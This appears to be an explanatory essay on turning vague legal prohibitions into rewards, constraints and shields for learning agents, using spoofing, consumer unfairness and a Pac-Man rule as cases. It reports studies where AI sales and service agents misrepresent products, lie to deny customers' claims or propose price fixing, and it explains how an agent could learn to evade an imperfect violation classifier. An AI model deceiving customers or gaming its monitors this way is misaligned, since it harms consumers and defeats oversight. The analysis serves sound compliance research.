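# Encoding Vague Legal Prohibitions in the Objectives and Constraints of Learning Agents

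## Vague prohibitions and the ways to put one into a learning agent

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number that scores the result, and adjusts its behaviour to get higher scores. Agents might be useful in markets and shops, on roads and in shipping lanes, but many of the laws that apply there forbid conduct in words that no program can test directly, such as "manipulation", "unfair practice" or failing to act "in ample time". To put such a prohibition into an agent, a designer has to turn the words into something that steers the training or blocks an action.

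A program that trades futures contracts, which are agreements to buy or sell something later at a price fixed now, might be told to maximise profit. It can place orders to buy (bids) and to sell (offers), and it can cancel any order that nobody has yet accepted. US law forbids spoofing. A spoofer who wants to sell a few contracts at a good price places a small offer slightly above the market and then places large bids with no wish to buy. Other traders mistake the large bids for demand, the price rises, somebody accepts the small offer, and the spoofer cancels the bids. In *United States v. Coscia* (2017), the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the conviction of Michael Coscia, who received 36 months in prison. He had commissioned a program to trade in this way, and it was designed to cancel its large orders if they came close to being filled.

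Somebody designed that program to spoof, but a learning agent can learn to do it without being designed to. If decoy orders raise its profit, and training happens to try them, training will reinforce them. The designers want to rule this out and have the text of the statute to work with. Congress banned any practice that is spoofing, has the character of spoofing or is known by that name in the trade, and defined spoofing in parentheses as "bidding or offering with the intent to cancel the bid or offer before ...". The agent's data feed includes prices, sizes and times, but not intent.

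### Rules and standards

Lawyers distinguish rules from standards. A rule specifies in advance what conduct violates it, such as driving faster than 100 km/h, while a standard such as "drive with due care" leaves that judgment to whoever applies it.

The subsection that bans spoofing also contains something close to a pure rule. It forbids "violating" bids and offers, which means buying above the lowest available offer or selling below the highest available bid. A program can check that by comparing two prices. Spoofing, by contrast, works largely as a standard, even though the statute defines it. *Antidisruptive Practices Authority* (2013), guidance from the US futures regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), lists what the agency will consider when distinguishing spoofing from honest trading: the market context, the person's pattern of trading, how the orders filled,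 and any other relevant circumstance.

Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, compared the two forms by cost. A rule typically costs more to create. A standard typically costs more to use, because people must work out what it requires before they act, and courts must work it out again afterward. People are also more likely to conform to a rule, since they can find out cheaply how it applies to them. Kaplow defines a rule as a law whose content lawmakers set before anyone acts, so a rule can be either simple or detailed.

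The designers of an agent need a training signal before training starts, but Congress left regulators, juries and judges to decide after the event what counts as spoofing. A designer who encodes "do not spoof" therefore has to work out in advance how the prohibition applies to every situation the agent may meet, which turns a standard into a rule.

Legislators have decent reasons for choosing vague words anyway. *Law Informs Code* (Nay, 2023) compares them to the parties to a contract, who cannot foresee every contingency; a standard lets people apply a shared understanding to situations that nobody listed. Precise boundaries also help evaders. When the CFTC consulted on its guidance, traders asked for precise exemptions. One firm wanted to exempt any order that other traders could have accepted, for however short a time, and others wanted to exempt any order that had partly filled. The final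 guidance contains neither exemption, and the CFTC stated that a partial fill does not automatically clear a trader. Under such exemptions, a profit-seeking program could have evaded the prohibition by exposing a decoy order for a millisecond or by letting one contract in five hundred trade.

Vague wording burdens people who mean to obey the law. Coscia argued that the spoofing ban was unconstitutionally vague. The Seventh Circuit disagreed, holding that the statute's parenthetical definition gave fair notice and that the need to prove intent prevented arbitrary enforcement. The court therefore upheld the ban partly because it requires proof of intent, which no program can read off the data.

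### Ambiguity, vagueness of degree and open texture

Words can be unclear in different ways, some easier for a designer to fix than others. An ambiguous word has separate meanings, as when "banks" in a by-law might mean lenders or riverbanks, and the designer can fix it by choosing one. A word that is vague in degree, like "heap" or "pink", has no sharp boundary. Setting a threshold removes most of this vagueness. *Open Texture and Analyticity* (Shapiro and Roberts, 2019) gives the example of agreeing to call a man "tall" from 1.835 metres upwards, and a designer can likewise set a threshold for a "large" order or a "quick" cancellation.

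Neither repair removes open texture. A concept has open texture if its clear cases leave some new cases undecided, however carefully it has been defined. The philosopher Friedrich Waismann introduced the idea in 1945 with the example of a cat. Suppose the animal next door looks, feels and purrs like a cat, but then grows to a gigantic size or comes back from the dead. The way people use the word "cat" doesn't settle whether it is a strange cat or a new species. Shapiro and Roberts say more precisely that a predicate P has open texture if there could be an object *a* such that neither the established use of P nor the non-linguistic facts determine whether P applies to *a*.

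Their example of "mother", taken from a dictionary of philosophy, is closer to the law. The word gave little trouble when the same woman normally produced the egg, carried the child and raised it. Once technology separates these roles, examining the facts further will not show which of the three women is the real mother. Open texture often comes to light when an assumption behind the normal use of a word stops holding.

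The spoofing ban rests on a similar assumption. An "intent to cancel" is easy to understand in a person who forms a plan and carries it out. A trained agent might cancel 98 per cent of its large bids although no engineer planned it and nothing in the program resembles a plan. A threshold at 98 or 99 per cent would settle whether this counts as intent only by stipulating an answer.

Philosophers dispute Waismann's account of open texture, which he described as the possibility of vagueness. A later article, *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture*, rejects that description and his apparent belief that only definitions draw boundaries. Others hold that scientific terms such as "gold" have no open texture because nature determines their boundaries. Designers encoding a statute don't need to settle these disputes, since scientific research won't discover the boundary of "unfair".

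The standard example of a vague prohibition in legal theory is a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a park, which Hart (1958) imagined in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*. The rule plainly forbids a car, but it is unclear whether it forbids bicycles, roller skates, toy cars or aeroplanes. Hart called the settled cases the core of the word and the doubtful ones its penumbra. He argued that deduction cannot decide the doubtful cases, because logic does not determine how to classify a particular thing, so somebody "must take the responsibility of deciding".

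Hart adopted the phrase "open texture" in 1961, crediting Waismann. Thornton (2023), in *Closing In on Open Texture*, argues that the two men meant different things by it, and that Hart's version is closer to ordinary vagueness in the law. The difference matters in practice because anyone can list Hart's borderline cases, such as bicycles and roller skates, and decide them in advance, whereas nobody thinks to list Waismann's.

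Hart also described a bad way of deciding cases that designers of reward functions may recognise. A judge pictures the standard vehicle, picks out some of its features (normally used on land, able to carry a person, self-propelled) and decides every other case by them. The features become a proxy, something measurable that stands in for the legal concept, as "cancelled within half a second" does for spoofing.

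Lon Fuller, who answered Hart in the same journal, doubted that a rule's words alone could settle even the core cases. Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, retells his counterexample, in which a group of patriots wants to mount a working military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is a vehicle in ordinary speech, but Fuller held that nobody could know whether the rule excluded it without asking what the rule was for. If he was right, a designer who encodes only the words will get some of the easy cases wrong as well. Schauer reads the disagreement as one about how formal law should be. Legal systems can differ on that, so the same rule might need one encoding where courts follow its wording and another where they follow its purpose.

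### How a reinforcement learning agent learns

The agent and its environment interact in steps, t = 0, 1, 2, …. At each step the environment is in some state sₜ. For the trading program, the state consists of the current prices, the orders on the book and the contracts it holds. The agent chooses an action aₜ, such as placing an order, cancelling one or waiting. The environment then moves to a new state s′ with probability T(sₜ, aₜ, s′), and the agent receives a reward R(sₜ, aₜ), which here is the profit or loss from that step. The policy π is the learned mapping from the agent's observations to its actions, and π(a|s) is the probability that it chooses action a in state s.

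Ashton (2021), in *What criminal and civil law tells us about Safe RL techniques*, gives the aim of training in its usual form:

π* = arg max over π of E[ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ) | π ]

The goal is to find the policy whose discounted return, the sum of its rewards over time with later ones weighted by a discount factor γ, is highest on average. The factor is above 0 and at most 1, and any value below 1 makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward of $10 counts as $9 if it is one step away and $8.10 if it is two steps away.

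Suppose the trading program can earn 4 immediately from an honest sale. Spoofing earns 0 at the first step, when the agent places the decoy bids, then 10 when its small offer fills, and 0 when it cancels the bids. The discounted return from spoofing is 0 + 0.9 × 10 + 0 = 9. Training therefore favors spoofing, because 9 is more than 4 and the formula has no term for how the agent made the money.

Most of this work also assumes the Markov property, which means that the current state and action alone determine the probabilities of what happens next. This assumption is about prediction, and it does not imply that the current state is enough to judge conduct.

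### Six places where a prohibition can enter

- A penalty is a cost subtracted from the reward, where the cost is a second number that counts or weighs suspected violations. Enough profit can outweigh it.
- A constraint is a ceiling on expected cost. The policy must stay under the ceiling while it maximises reward, so extra profit buys no extra violations.
- A shield is a separate component that removes forbidden actions before the agent can take them.
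- A classifier is a model that engineers train on labelled examples, and that scores how likely a piece of conduct is to be of the prohibited kind.
- A language model can act as judge. It receives the text of the law and a record of what the agent did, and returns a verdict. Engineers can use the verdict as a reward, or as a veto, which removes an offending example from the training data.
- In human review a person watches the agent and blocks or labels its actions. Ashton doubts that this could work in trading, where decisions come faster than any overseer can follow.

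Designers usually have to combine these methods. Penalties, constraints and shields all depend on a finding that some conduct is unlawful, which a classifier, language model or reviewer can supply. The finding affects the agent only once an engineer connects it to a penalty, constraint or shield.

### What a breach depends on

How hard the finding is depends on the law. Ashton sorts laws by what a learning agent would have to take into account to obey them. The list is not exhaustive, and Ashton warns that it comes from a computer scientist rather than a legal practitioner, but it separates problems that would otherwise all be called "compliance".

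The simplest laws restrict states. For example, a car must stay below 30 miles per hour in town, and a drone must not fly near the airport. The present situation is normally enough to tell whether someone is breaking such a law, though context can matter. A solid line down the middle of the road generally forbids overtaking, but a driver may be allowed to overtake a stationary vehicle that is blocking the lane.

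Other laws forbid a state only if the agent caused it. The UK's financial regulator prohibits trading algorithms from creating or contributing to disorderly market conditions. Because a market can become disorderly without the agent's involvement, there is a violation only if the restricted state occurred and the agent's actions foreseeably caused it. Testing the second condition requires a causal model that can compare what happened with what would have happened had the agent acted otherwise. Research on physical safety seldom needed such a model, because the cause seldom mattered. For example, a drone should not be above a volcano, whether it flew there or the wind carried it.

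Laws on action sequences forbid a course of conduct, regardless of the resulting state. Careless driving is an offence in the UK even if nobody is hurt, and the evidence is what the driver did over time. Some offences require both conduct and a result, such as causing death by careless driving, where a court needs proof of the driver's conduct, the death and the causal link between them.

Inchoate offences, such as attempted murder and possession of drugs with intent to supply, concern harm that may never happen. Applying them to an agent requires somebody to forecast where its behaviour was heading, given what it has done and the policy it follows. Many agents are "model-free", which means that they learn which actions lead to reward without learning to predict what else those actions will cause. A legal test based on what the accused foresaw is hard to apply to such an agent, but a test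 based on what was foreseeable can still be applied.

Finally, some laws depend on purpose. Murder and spoofing both require intent, and Ashton places spoofing among the offences where a court must establish the accused's purpose. The CFTC holds that recklessness is not enough for spoofing, and that cancelling an order in good faith is lawful. It adds that a single instance can break the law if the intent is there, even without a longer pattern.

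Suppose two trading programs face the same order book, hold the same contracts, and are each about to cancel a bid for 500 contracts. The first placed its bid an hour ago in order to buy, but the bid hasn't filled. The second placed its bid two seconds ago, and its small offer has just filled at the higher price. If the state consists of the book and the holdings, a cost C(s, a) is the same for both cancellations, so it penalizes both the honest trader and the spoofer or neither. A policy π(a|s) likewise cannot learn to cancel in one case and refrain in the other.

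The remedy is to let the policy depend on the history of observations and actions, hₜ = (o₁, a₁, o₂, a₂, …, oₜ). Researchers already do this for agents that see only part of their environment, and Ashton argues that law-abiding agents will need it even when they see everything. It makes learning harder because the policy has more cases to cover. With 10 possible observations and 3 possible actions, there are 10 cases if the policy depends only on the current observation, but 10⁵ × 3⁴, or about 8 million, if it depends on the last five observations and the actions between them. A designer can sometimes use a flag in the state that records "a forbidden sequence has occurred" instead, but each further law of this kind adds another flag. Memory is still the easiest of these demands to meet, and agents that run on language models routinely take in long records.

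However, a record of past orders does not show why a trader placed them. Futures traders told the CFTC that they sometimes enter larger orders than they need, to make sure a hedge goes through, and then cancel the remainder. The resulting record can look much like spoofing. One trade association wrote that, unless the CFTC required proof of manipulative intent, some legitimate practices would be "objectively indistinguishable" from the prohibited ones. The CFTC declined to require that proof, and relies on the intent to cancel and the facts of each case.

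### Encoding, determination and learning

Ashton divides the engineering into three tasks and recommends taking them in order, while allowing that in practice they run together.

The first step is to write the law in a form that a machine can interpret. A speed limit can be written as an inequality. Laws about sequences need a language with words like "always", "until" and "next", which temporal logics provide. Some of those logics can also express probability and causation, but in 2021 Ashton knew of none that could express intent. The number of laws is also a difficulty, because an agent in a regulated setting faces many at once. Where obeying one law means breaking another, the encoding needs an order of priority.

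Determination is the task of deciding whether given conduct breaks the law as encoded. Ashton describes an arbiter, a function Γ that returns "legal" or "illegal". The inputs Γ needs depend on the kind of law. A speed limit requires only the current state, while careless driving requires the history hₜ. Judging an attempt also requires the agent's policy, and judging intent may further require the agent's reward function or its own estimates of the value of different states. Someone must also translate between the agent's numerical inputs and legal terms such as "vehicle" and "orderly market". Classifiers and language-model judges partly bypass the encoding task because they produce a verdict from examples or from the statute's own words.

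Open texture is a problem for Γ because Γ has only two possible outputs, and for a case in the penumbra neither is correct until somebody with authority has decided. Questions of legality, unlike questions of ethics, always reach closure, as Ashton notes, citing the legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt. But a court decides them after the conduct, and the designer needs the output of Γ beforehand.

The last task is learning under the restriction. Ashton concludes that, besides a memory, the agent will need a model of its environment to predict the results of its actions, and a causal model wherever the law depends on causation. Because an agent learns by trial and error, one trained under a penalty or a constraint may take many unlawful actions before it settles on a lawful policy. On a live exchange, those would be real violations. Designers can train the agent in a simulator instead, where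 a bad policy does almost no harm. But if the simulator's builders misjudged how other traders respond to a large bid, a policy that was lawful in the simulator may be unlawful in the real market.

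## Unfair commercial practices: a sales agent under a penalty or a constraint

Besides the reward, a penalty or constraint needs only a number for each suspected violation, but in consumer law that number can be hard to supply. An online shop might train a chat agent to sell by rewarding it for revenue, which the shop can measure exactly. In the US and the EU, the shop must also avoid unfair practices, and the legal tests for unfairness depend on concepts that do not appear in sales records.

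### The US and EU tests

Section 45 of Title 15 of the US Code bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices in or affecting commerce". Under subsection (n), the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the ban, may call a practice unfair only if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it. Congress took this test from a policy statement in which the FTC had accepted that not every consumer injury is legally unfair.

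Deception is a separate wrong and easier to prove. According to an advertising law outline from the New York Intellectual Property Law Association (NYIPLA), an advertisement is deceptive if it contains a misstatement or omission that would probably mislead reasonable consumers and matters to their decision to buy. The FTC need not prove actual injury.

Under the European Union's *Directive 2005/29/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2005), a practice is unfair if it is contrary to professional diligence and materially distorts, or is likely to materially distort, the average consumer's economic behaviour. Professional diligence is the skill and care that people may reasonably expect of a trader, in line with honest practice and good faith in that trade. The directive defines material distortion as appreciably impairing consumers' ability to make an informed decision, causing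 them to take a decision they would not otherwise have taken. If a practice targets a particularly vulnerable group, the test uses the average member of that group.

On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed replacing the directive with a directly applicable regulation, the Digital Fairness Act. Its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) keeps the general test and adds specific rules, including a blacklist of ten "dark patterns", interface designs that trick or push people into choices. In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) gives fake notifications and repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision as examples. She welcomes the list because complex case-by-case assessments of unfairness have done little to stop such designs.

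In Kaplow's terms, the proposal adds rules alongside a standard. A breach of the new digital obligations would be unfair without further proof, as EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains, and the Commission could itself extend the blacklist. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, want that power to cover the older, non-digital entries too. Parliament and the member states' governments have yet to take positions, so the 2005 directive still applies. If the proposal passes, designers will have to screen for ten more patterns and still account for the general test.

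### Training on sales alone

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) examined what a model learns when customers' choices are the only training signal. They trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches for 1,024 Amazon electronics products. For each product, the model wrote competing pitches, and 20 simulated customers each picked the one they preferred. GPT-4o-mini played the customers, using different personas. In rejection fine-tuning, the model learned to imitate the pitch that most customers chose. In text feedback, it also learned to predict what the customers thought of each pitch. They then tested the models on 1,024 new products and had GPT-4o check every pitch against the product description.

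| Model and training | Win rate against the untrained model | Pitches with misrepresentation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, untrained | – | 0.91% |
| Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 50.08% | 1.43% |
| Qwen, text feedback | 50.52% | 1.27% |
| Llama, untrained | – | 2.28% |
| Llama, rejection fine-tuning | 56.26% | 2.41% |
| Llama, text feedback | 55.93% | 2.60% |

In one example, the trained model described a watch case as "silicone" although the product description did not mention silicone. The gain in persuasiveness also held for people, who preferred the pitch from Llama with text feedback in 520 of 925 comparisons.

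The effect is smaller than the abstract suggests. The abstract pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the sales figure comes from rejection fine-tuning and the deception figure from text feedback. The 14.0% is also a relative rise, from 2.28% to 2.60% of pitches, or about three more in a thousand. Qwen's misrepresentation rose by more than half although its sales hardly improved, so better selling can't fully explain the increase in misrepresentation.

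A financial incentive can produce far more deception without any training. *KnownLieBench*, the benchmark in *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), has a model act as a customer-service agent handling refunds, deposits, debts and similar matters. The researchers first ask the model a neutral question to confirm it knows what the customer is owed. They then give it a private business reason to deny the claim, without telling it to lie. In this setting, 18 models lied in about 24% of cases on average. GPT-5.5 never lied, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro lied in 52 to 54% of cases.

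The same researchers also fine-tuned a few open models. Training for honesty reduced lying, but training that favoured the company did not significantly increase it, which is in tension with El and Zou's result. Another training run made lies more successful without making them clearly more frequent, a change that a cost function counting only lies would not capture.

Sellers also deceive each other. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,583 emails between AI agents running competing vending-machine businesses in a simulation. The agents had instructions to be profitable, which neither encouraged nor forbade deception. The researchers' classifier labelled 12.6% of the emails as misaligned, mostly for false factual claims, though some proposed fixing prices. The odds of an email being labelled misaligned were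 1.58 times higher when the sender was short of stock. Consumer law does not cover messages between businesses, but an agent that lies to a competitor when stock runs low might lie to customers too.

The most favourable evidence comes from a company's trial of its own product. In *Selling in the Wild*, Tannenbaum (2026) randomly assigned 14.8 million visitors on 100 websites to no agent, a general model (GPT-5.2), a sales-trained agent called Javo or, on some sites, human staff. Javo's developers had trained it to prefer replies that had preceded progress towards a purchase, and added 34,000 examples that taught it limits, such as making no claims absent from the catalogue. Revenue per visitor was 10.0% higher with Javo than with no agent. Auditors found unsupported claims in 0.15% of Javo's turns, against 0.56% for GPT-5.2, and pressure tactics such as false urgency in 0.01%, against 0.05%.

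Tannenbaum runs the company that operates Javo and reports no independent statistical review. The auditors sampled 2,000 Javo conversations with a median of eight messages, so the 0.01% figure probably comes from one or two turns. Still, the trial suggests that training an agent for sales need not increase deception if the training also includes limits.

### Writing the legal elements as costs

In the formulas below, 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 if it is false. The US test then becomes

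C_US = 1[H ≥ h₀] × 1[consumers cannot reasonably avoid H] × 1[H > B]

where H is the injury, h₀ is the smallest injury that counts as substantial, and B is the benefit to consumers or competition. The EU test becomes

C_EU = 1[care falls below professional diligence] × 1[the practice appreciably impairs informed choice] × 1[the impairment changes the decision]

For simplicity, both formulas omit the words "likely to". Each cost equals 1 only if all three factors equal 1, so a designer has to estimate every factor.

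| Element | What a shop can measure | What somebody must judge |
|---|---|---|
| Substantial injury (US) | Refunds, cancellations, complaints | How much injury is substantial |
| Not reasonably avoidable (US) | How many customers notice the tactic or escape it | How much effort to expect of a customer |
| Not outweighed by benefits (US) | Lower prices, time saved | Which benefits count, and for how much |
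| Professional diligence (EU) | False product claims, blacklisted tactics | What honest practice requires in the trade |
| Material distortion (EU) | Change in purchases in a randomised trial | Whether the practice impaired the choice or informed it |

Refunds and complaints are the obvious measures of injury, and Tannenbaum's trial used them. Javo's return rate was 4.0%, against 4.1% with no agent, and complaints were 0.18 per thousand visitors, against 0.20. But customers complain only about what they notice. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 people to choose an e-book, after secretly marking a fifth of the catalogue as sponsored. When a chatbot only listed sponsored books first, 26.8% of participants chose one. When it promoted them, 61.2% did, yet only 22.3% of those participants noticed any bias. They were also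 about as willing as the others to keep their book instead of taking a dollar, so a measure based on refunds and complaints would have registered almost nothing.

A cost function that checks each sale against h₀ will also miss injuries that are substantial only across the practice as a whole. The FTC can treat a small harm to a large number of people as substantial. A loss of $2 looks trivial in one sale, but it comes to $2 million over a million customers.

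Whether customers can avoid being steered depends on what they know. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) reports that a user prompt of about thirty tokens removed the sponsored-recommendation effect in all twelve models tested, though harmful sponsored products remained a problem. But customers who do not notice the steering have no reason to type such a prompt, and most of Salvi and colleagues' participants noticed nothing. This weakens any argument by a shop that its customers could have avoided the steering.

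Distortion looks easier because a randomised trial can directly measure how a practice changes decisions, but somebody still has to decide whether the change came from impairment. In Salvi and colleagues' experiment, active promotion raised the choice of sponsored books by 34.4 percentage points compared with placement alone. Honest advice changes decisions too. A shop assistant who mentions that a jacket is not waterproof may lose one sale and make another. The designer also cannot simply average over real customers, because according to the directive's recitals the average-consumer test "is not a statistical test".

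A sales agent can mislead a customer even if every statement it makes is true. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) describes a shopping assistant that asks only about the attribute on which a sponsored product excels. The customer can end up with a worse product even though they answer truthfully, the recommender uses the answer faithfully, and no single message in the conversation deserves a cost of 1.

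### The constrained Markov decision process

Suppose the designer nevertheless has a usable cost C(s, a). A constrained Markov decision process adds that cost and a ceiling d to the ordinary learning problem:

maximise J_R(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ) | π ]

subject to J_C(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ C(sₜ, aₜ) | π ] ≤ d

If the agent handles each customer in a single step, and the cost is 1 for an unfair sale and 0 otherwise, J_C is the share of customers the agent treats unfairly. A ceiling of d = 0.05 then allows the agent to treat up to 5% of customers unfairly.

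The usual way to solve the problem is to turn the constraint into a penalty whose size changes during training. The Lagrangian combines both quantities:

L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ (J_C(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0

The multiplier λ acts as a price per violation. Training looks for the policy that maximises L, while adjusting λ in the opposite direction:

1. Run the current policy on a batch of customers and estimate its violation rate, Ĵ_C.
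2. Set λ to max(0, λ + η(Ĵ_C − d)), where η is a step size. The price rises if the rate is above the ceiling and falls if it is below.
3. Improve the policy by ordinary reinforcement learning, with R − λC as the reward.
4. Repeat with a new batch.

With this method, the policy's cost can far exceed the ceiling before λ settles. Achiam and colleagues (2017) addressed that problem in *Constrained Policy Optimization* by keeping each policy update small and choosing it so that the predicted cost stayed under the ceiling. This made the policy nearly satisfy the constraint throughout training. They tested the method on simulated robots. Dai and colleagues (2023) brought the Lagrangian method to language models in *Safe RLHF*, with one learned model scoring helpfulness and another scoring harm. *SafeVLA* (2025) applied constrained learning to models that control robots.

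Javo's developers trained the agent on examples of the limits, filtered its statements about prices and policies, and used ceilings to judge the finished agent, rather than solving a constrained problem of this kind. In a sales benchmark, a version trained without those examples scored 7.13 out of 10, against 7.01 for the full version, so the limits reduced sales performance very little. On a test of following shop policy, the version without the examples succeeded in 58% of tasks, against 73% for the full version.

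### A worked example

A sales agent has two scripts. The honest script earns 10 per customer. The pressure script earns 16, but 20% of the sales it makes are unfair. For simplicity, every customer buys. If the agent uses pressure on a share p of customers, it earns 10 + 6p per customer on average and treats a share 0.2p of customers unfairly.

With a ceiling of 5%, 0.2p must not exceed 0.05, so p can be at most a quarter. The best permitted policy pressures a quarter of customers and earns 11.5.

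With a fixed penalty of λ per violation, the pressure script is worth 16 − 0.2λ, which equals 10 when λ = 30. Below 30 the agent always uses pressure, and above 30 it never does. At exactly 30 every mixture scores the same, so no fixed penalty reliably produces the policy that uses pressure on a quarter of customers.

The Lagrangian method reaches it only on average. Suppose λ starts at 0, η is 80, and the agent switches completely to whichever script is currently worth more. It begins with pressure, and each batch under pressure raises λ by 80 × (0.20 − 0.05) = 12, so λ goes to 12, 24 and 36. The honest script is now worth more, and each honest batch lowers λ by 80 × 0.05 = 4, to 32 and then 28. Pressure is then worth more again, and the next batch raises λ to 40. From then on the agent repeats one batch of pressure and three of honesty. The average violation rate is exactly 5%, but a developer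 who stops training at the wrong moment ships an agent that always uses pressure. Real training uses smaller steps and policies that mix scripts, which reduces these swings.

The penalty's all-or-nothing effect also depends on customers being identical. If pressure adds more profit from some customers than from others, a penalty will restrict it to the most profitable ones, and a well-chosen penalty can match the result of a ceiling. A ceiling also concentrates the harm on those customers. Suppose pressure earns 12 extra from the vulnerable half of customers and nothing extra from the rest, and 20% of pressured sales are unfair in both groups. The best policy under the 5% ceiling then pressures half of the vulnerable customers and no one else, so the violation rate is 10% among vulnerable customers and zero among the rest.

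A separate ceiling for each group would prevent this, but the shop would have to know which customers are vulnerable. Tannenbaum's agent did not ask for or infer age, health status or financial hardship, and the proposed EU rules on personalised advertising and pricing would not oblige traders to process additional personal data to find out.

### Missed violations and false alarms

The figures so far assume a perfect cost signal. If the signal detects only half the violations, the pressure script appears unfair in 10% of sales instead of 20%. The agent can then use pressure on half its customers and keep the measured rate at 5%, earning 13 while the true rate is 10%. The break-even penalty also doubles, from 30 to 60. In general, if the signal detects a fraction q of violations, the true rate under a binding ceiling is d/q. When q falls to a quarter, the agent can use pressure on every customer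 without exceeding the ceiling.

Customers who trust the seller more catch fewer lies. In *KnownLieBench*, simulated customers with low trust caught 72% of the lies told by the 11 models that lied most, while those with high trust caught 32%. If a shop relied on such customers to report violations, a 5% ceiling on reported violations would allow a true rate of about 7% with distrustful customers and 16% with trusting ones.

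A classifier might do better than complaints. In *Dark patterns in e-commerce*, Yada and colleagues (2022) trained language models to recognise dark patterns in short texts from shopping websites, such as countdown messages and claims of low stock. The best model was right 97.5% of the time in cross-validation. But dark patterns were far more common in that dataset than they should be in an honest agent's messages. Suppose a classifier catches 97.5% of violations and wrongly flags 2.5% of fair sales. If 5% of sales are unfair, about two-thirds of its flags are correct, but if only 0.1% are unfair, fewer than 4% of its flags are correct.

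In the worked example, such a classifier would flag 2.5% of sales under the honest script and 21.5% under the pressure script. A 5% ceiling on flags would let the agent pressure at most 13% of customers, which is stricter than the designer intended. Even a perfectly honest agent could not meet a ceiling of 0.1%, the figure Tannenbaum set for pressure tactics, so λ would rise throughout training.

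High accuracy on short texts is also weak evidence of accuracy on conversations. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) gives the example of a support agent that sells a customer a laptop without the features they want and dodges their questions with vague, promotional phrases. This conversation scores zero on a count of false claims, but 0.6, which the researchers treat as high, on a measure that compares what the customer comes to believe with the laptop's true specifications. The second measure is closer to what consumer law protects, but it requires access to the customer's beliefs, which are available in a simulation and mostly hidden in a real shop.

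Training makes these gaps worse. An agent that gets more reward from pressure will drift towards the forms of pressure the classifier misses, so a detection rate measured before training may not hold afterwards. Human auditors would have to keep checking new conversations, including ones the classifier passed.

### A permitted rate of violations

Article 5 of the directive simply prohibits unfair commercial practices. Neither legal test permits breaking the law in one sale out of twenty, which a 5% ceiling seems to allow.

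The usual reply is that firms and regulators already tolerate some errors. No shop with human staff eliminates every misleading remark, and Tannenbaum's trial allowed unsupported claims in up to 1.0% of the agent's turns, but no unauthorised offers. Legal standards also allow some leeway, since the FTC ignores insubstantial injuries and a practice that misleads only unusually careless people may pass the EU's average-consumer test.

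That reply justifies tolerating mistakes, but the constrained agent in the example isn't making mistakes. It pressures a quarter of its customers because pressure is profitable, and only the ceiling keeps it from pressuring more. Whenever violations are profitable, the best constrained policy will tend to use the whole allowance. The 5% is also an average over customers who received different scripts, whereas both legal tests apply to a practice. A regulator could examine the pressure script by itself, find that it is unfair in 20% of sales, and disregard the customers the shop treated honestly. The training configuration would then show that the shop had chosen its rate of violations in advance.

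A ceiling is easier to defend as an allowance for errors in the signal. If the classifier flags 2.5% of sales under a script that lawyers have approved, the designer can set d at 2.5%, which in the example leaves no room for pressure. But an agent that writes its own messages might learn phrasings that cause fewer false alarms, then commit real violations without exceeding the ceiling. A designer who doesn't want the agent to commit any violations for profit can give the prohibition strict priority over reward, so that the agent pursues profit only among the actions that comply.

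## Norms with exceptions: a logic-based supervisor for a game-playing agent

To give a prohibition strict priority over reward, an agent must identify at every step which available actions comply. This is easy for a single speed limit but harder for a body of law in which some provisions define terms, others make exceptions, and a few conflict. *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues, 2021) describes a module that identifies these actions by formal logic while the agent runs. Its inputs are the current situation and a list of norms, each a single obligation, prohibition or permission written in machine-readable form.

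Neufeld and colleagues tested the supervisor on an agent that plays the arcade game Pac-Man under a rule against eating ghosts. The rule is not a real law, but they hold that legal and ethical norms differ only in how they arise, not in what follows from them. The game's code determines what happens in every position, so the test shows what logic can do without one difficulty of real law, disputes over facts.

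### From game state to permitted moves

Pac-Man moves through a maze, gaining 10 points for each food pellet and losing 1 point per time step. He gains 500 points for clearing the maze and loses 500 if a ghost catches him. Eating either of two power pellets makes the ghosts "scared" for a while, during which Pac-Man can eat them for 200 points each. The test maze had 97 food pellets and two ghosts, one blue and one orange, which moved at random. The highest possible score was 2,170, or 1,370 without eating ghosts, so following the rule lowers a perfect player's score by 800 points.

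The researchers attached the supervisor to an agent that had already learned to play. At each step it does the following:

1. It translates the game state into facts. For example, Pac-Man is at (2,3), a ghost is at (2,4), and the ghost is scared.
2. It adds the norms. The main one forbids eating a ghost, but the agent can only move north, south, east or west, or stay put. Further rules therefore state when a move counts as eating. Moving north does so if a scared ghost is within one cell of the square to the north. This is deliberately cautious, since the ghost may wander off.
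3. A theorem prover called SPINdle derives what follows. Here it derives prohibitions on moving north and on staying put.
4. The supervisor removes those moves, and the agent picks whichever remaining move its training rates highest.

If no move complies, the supervisor scores each one as the number of norms it would apply minus the number it would defeat, then passes the highest-scoring moves to the agent. In this mode the supervisor is a kind of shield, but there is no proof that the agent will still have a lawful move later.

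In 100 games without the supervisor, an agent trained to hunt ghosts ate an average of 0.89 blue and 0.81 orange ghosts per game. With the supervisor, it ate none. Its average score fell from 1,503.5 to 1,211.7, but its win rate rose from 87% to 92%.

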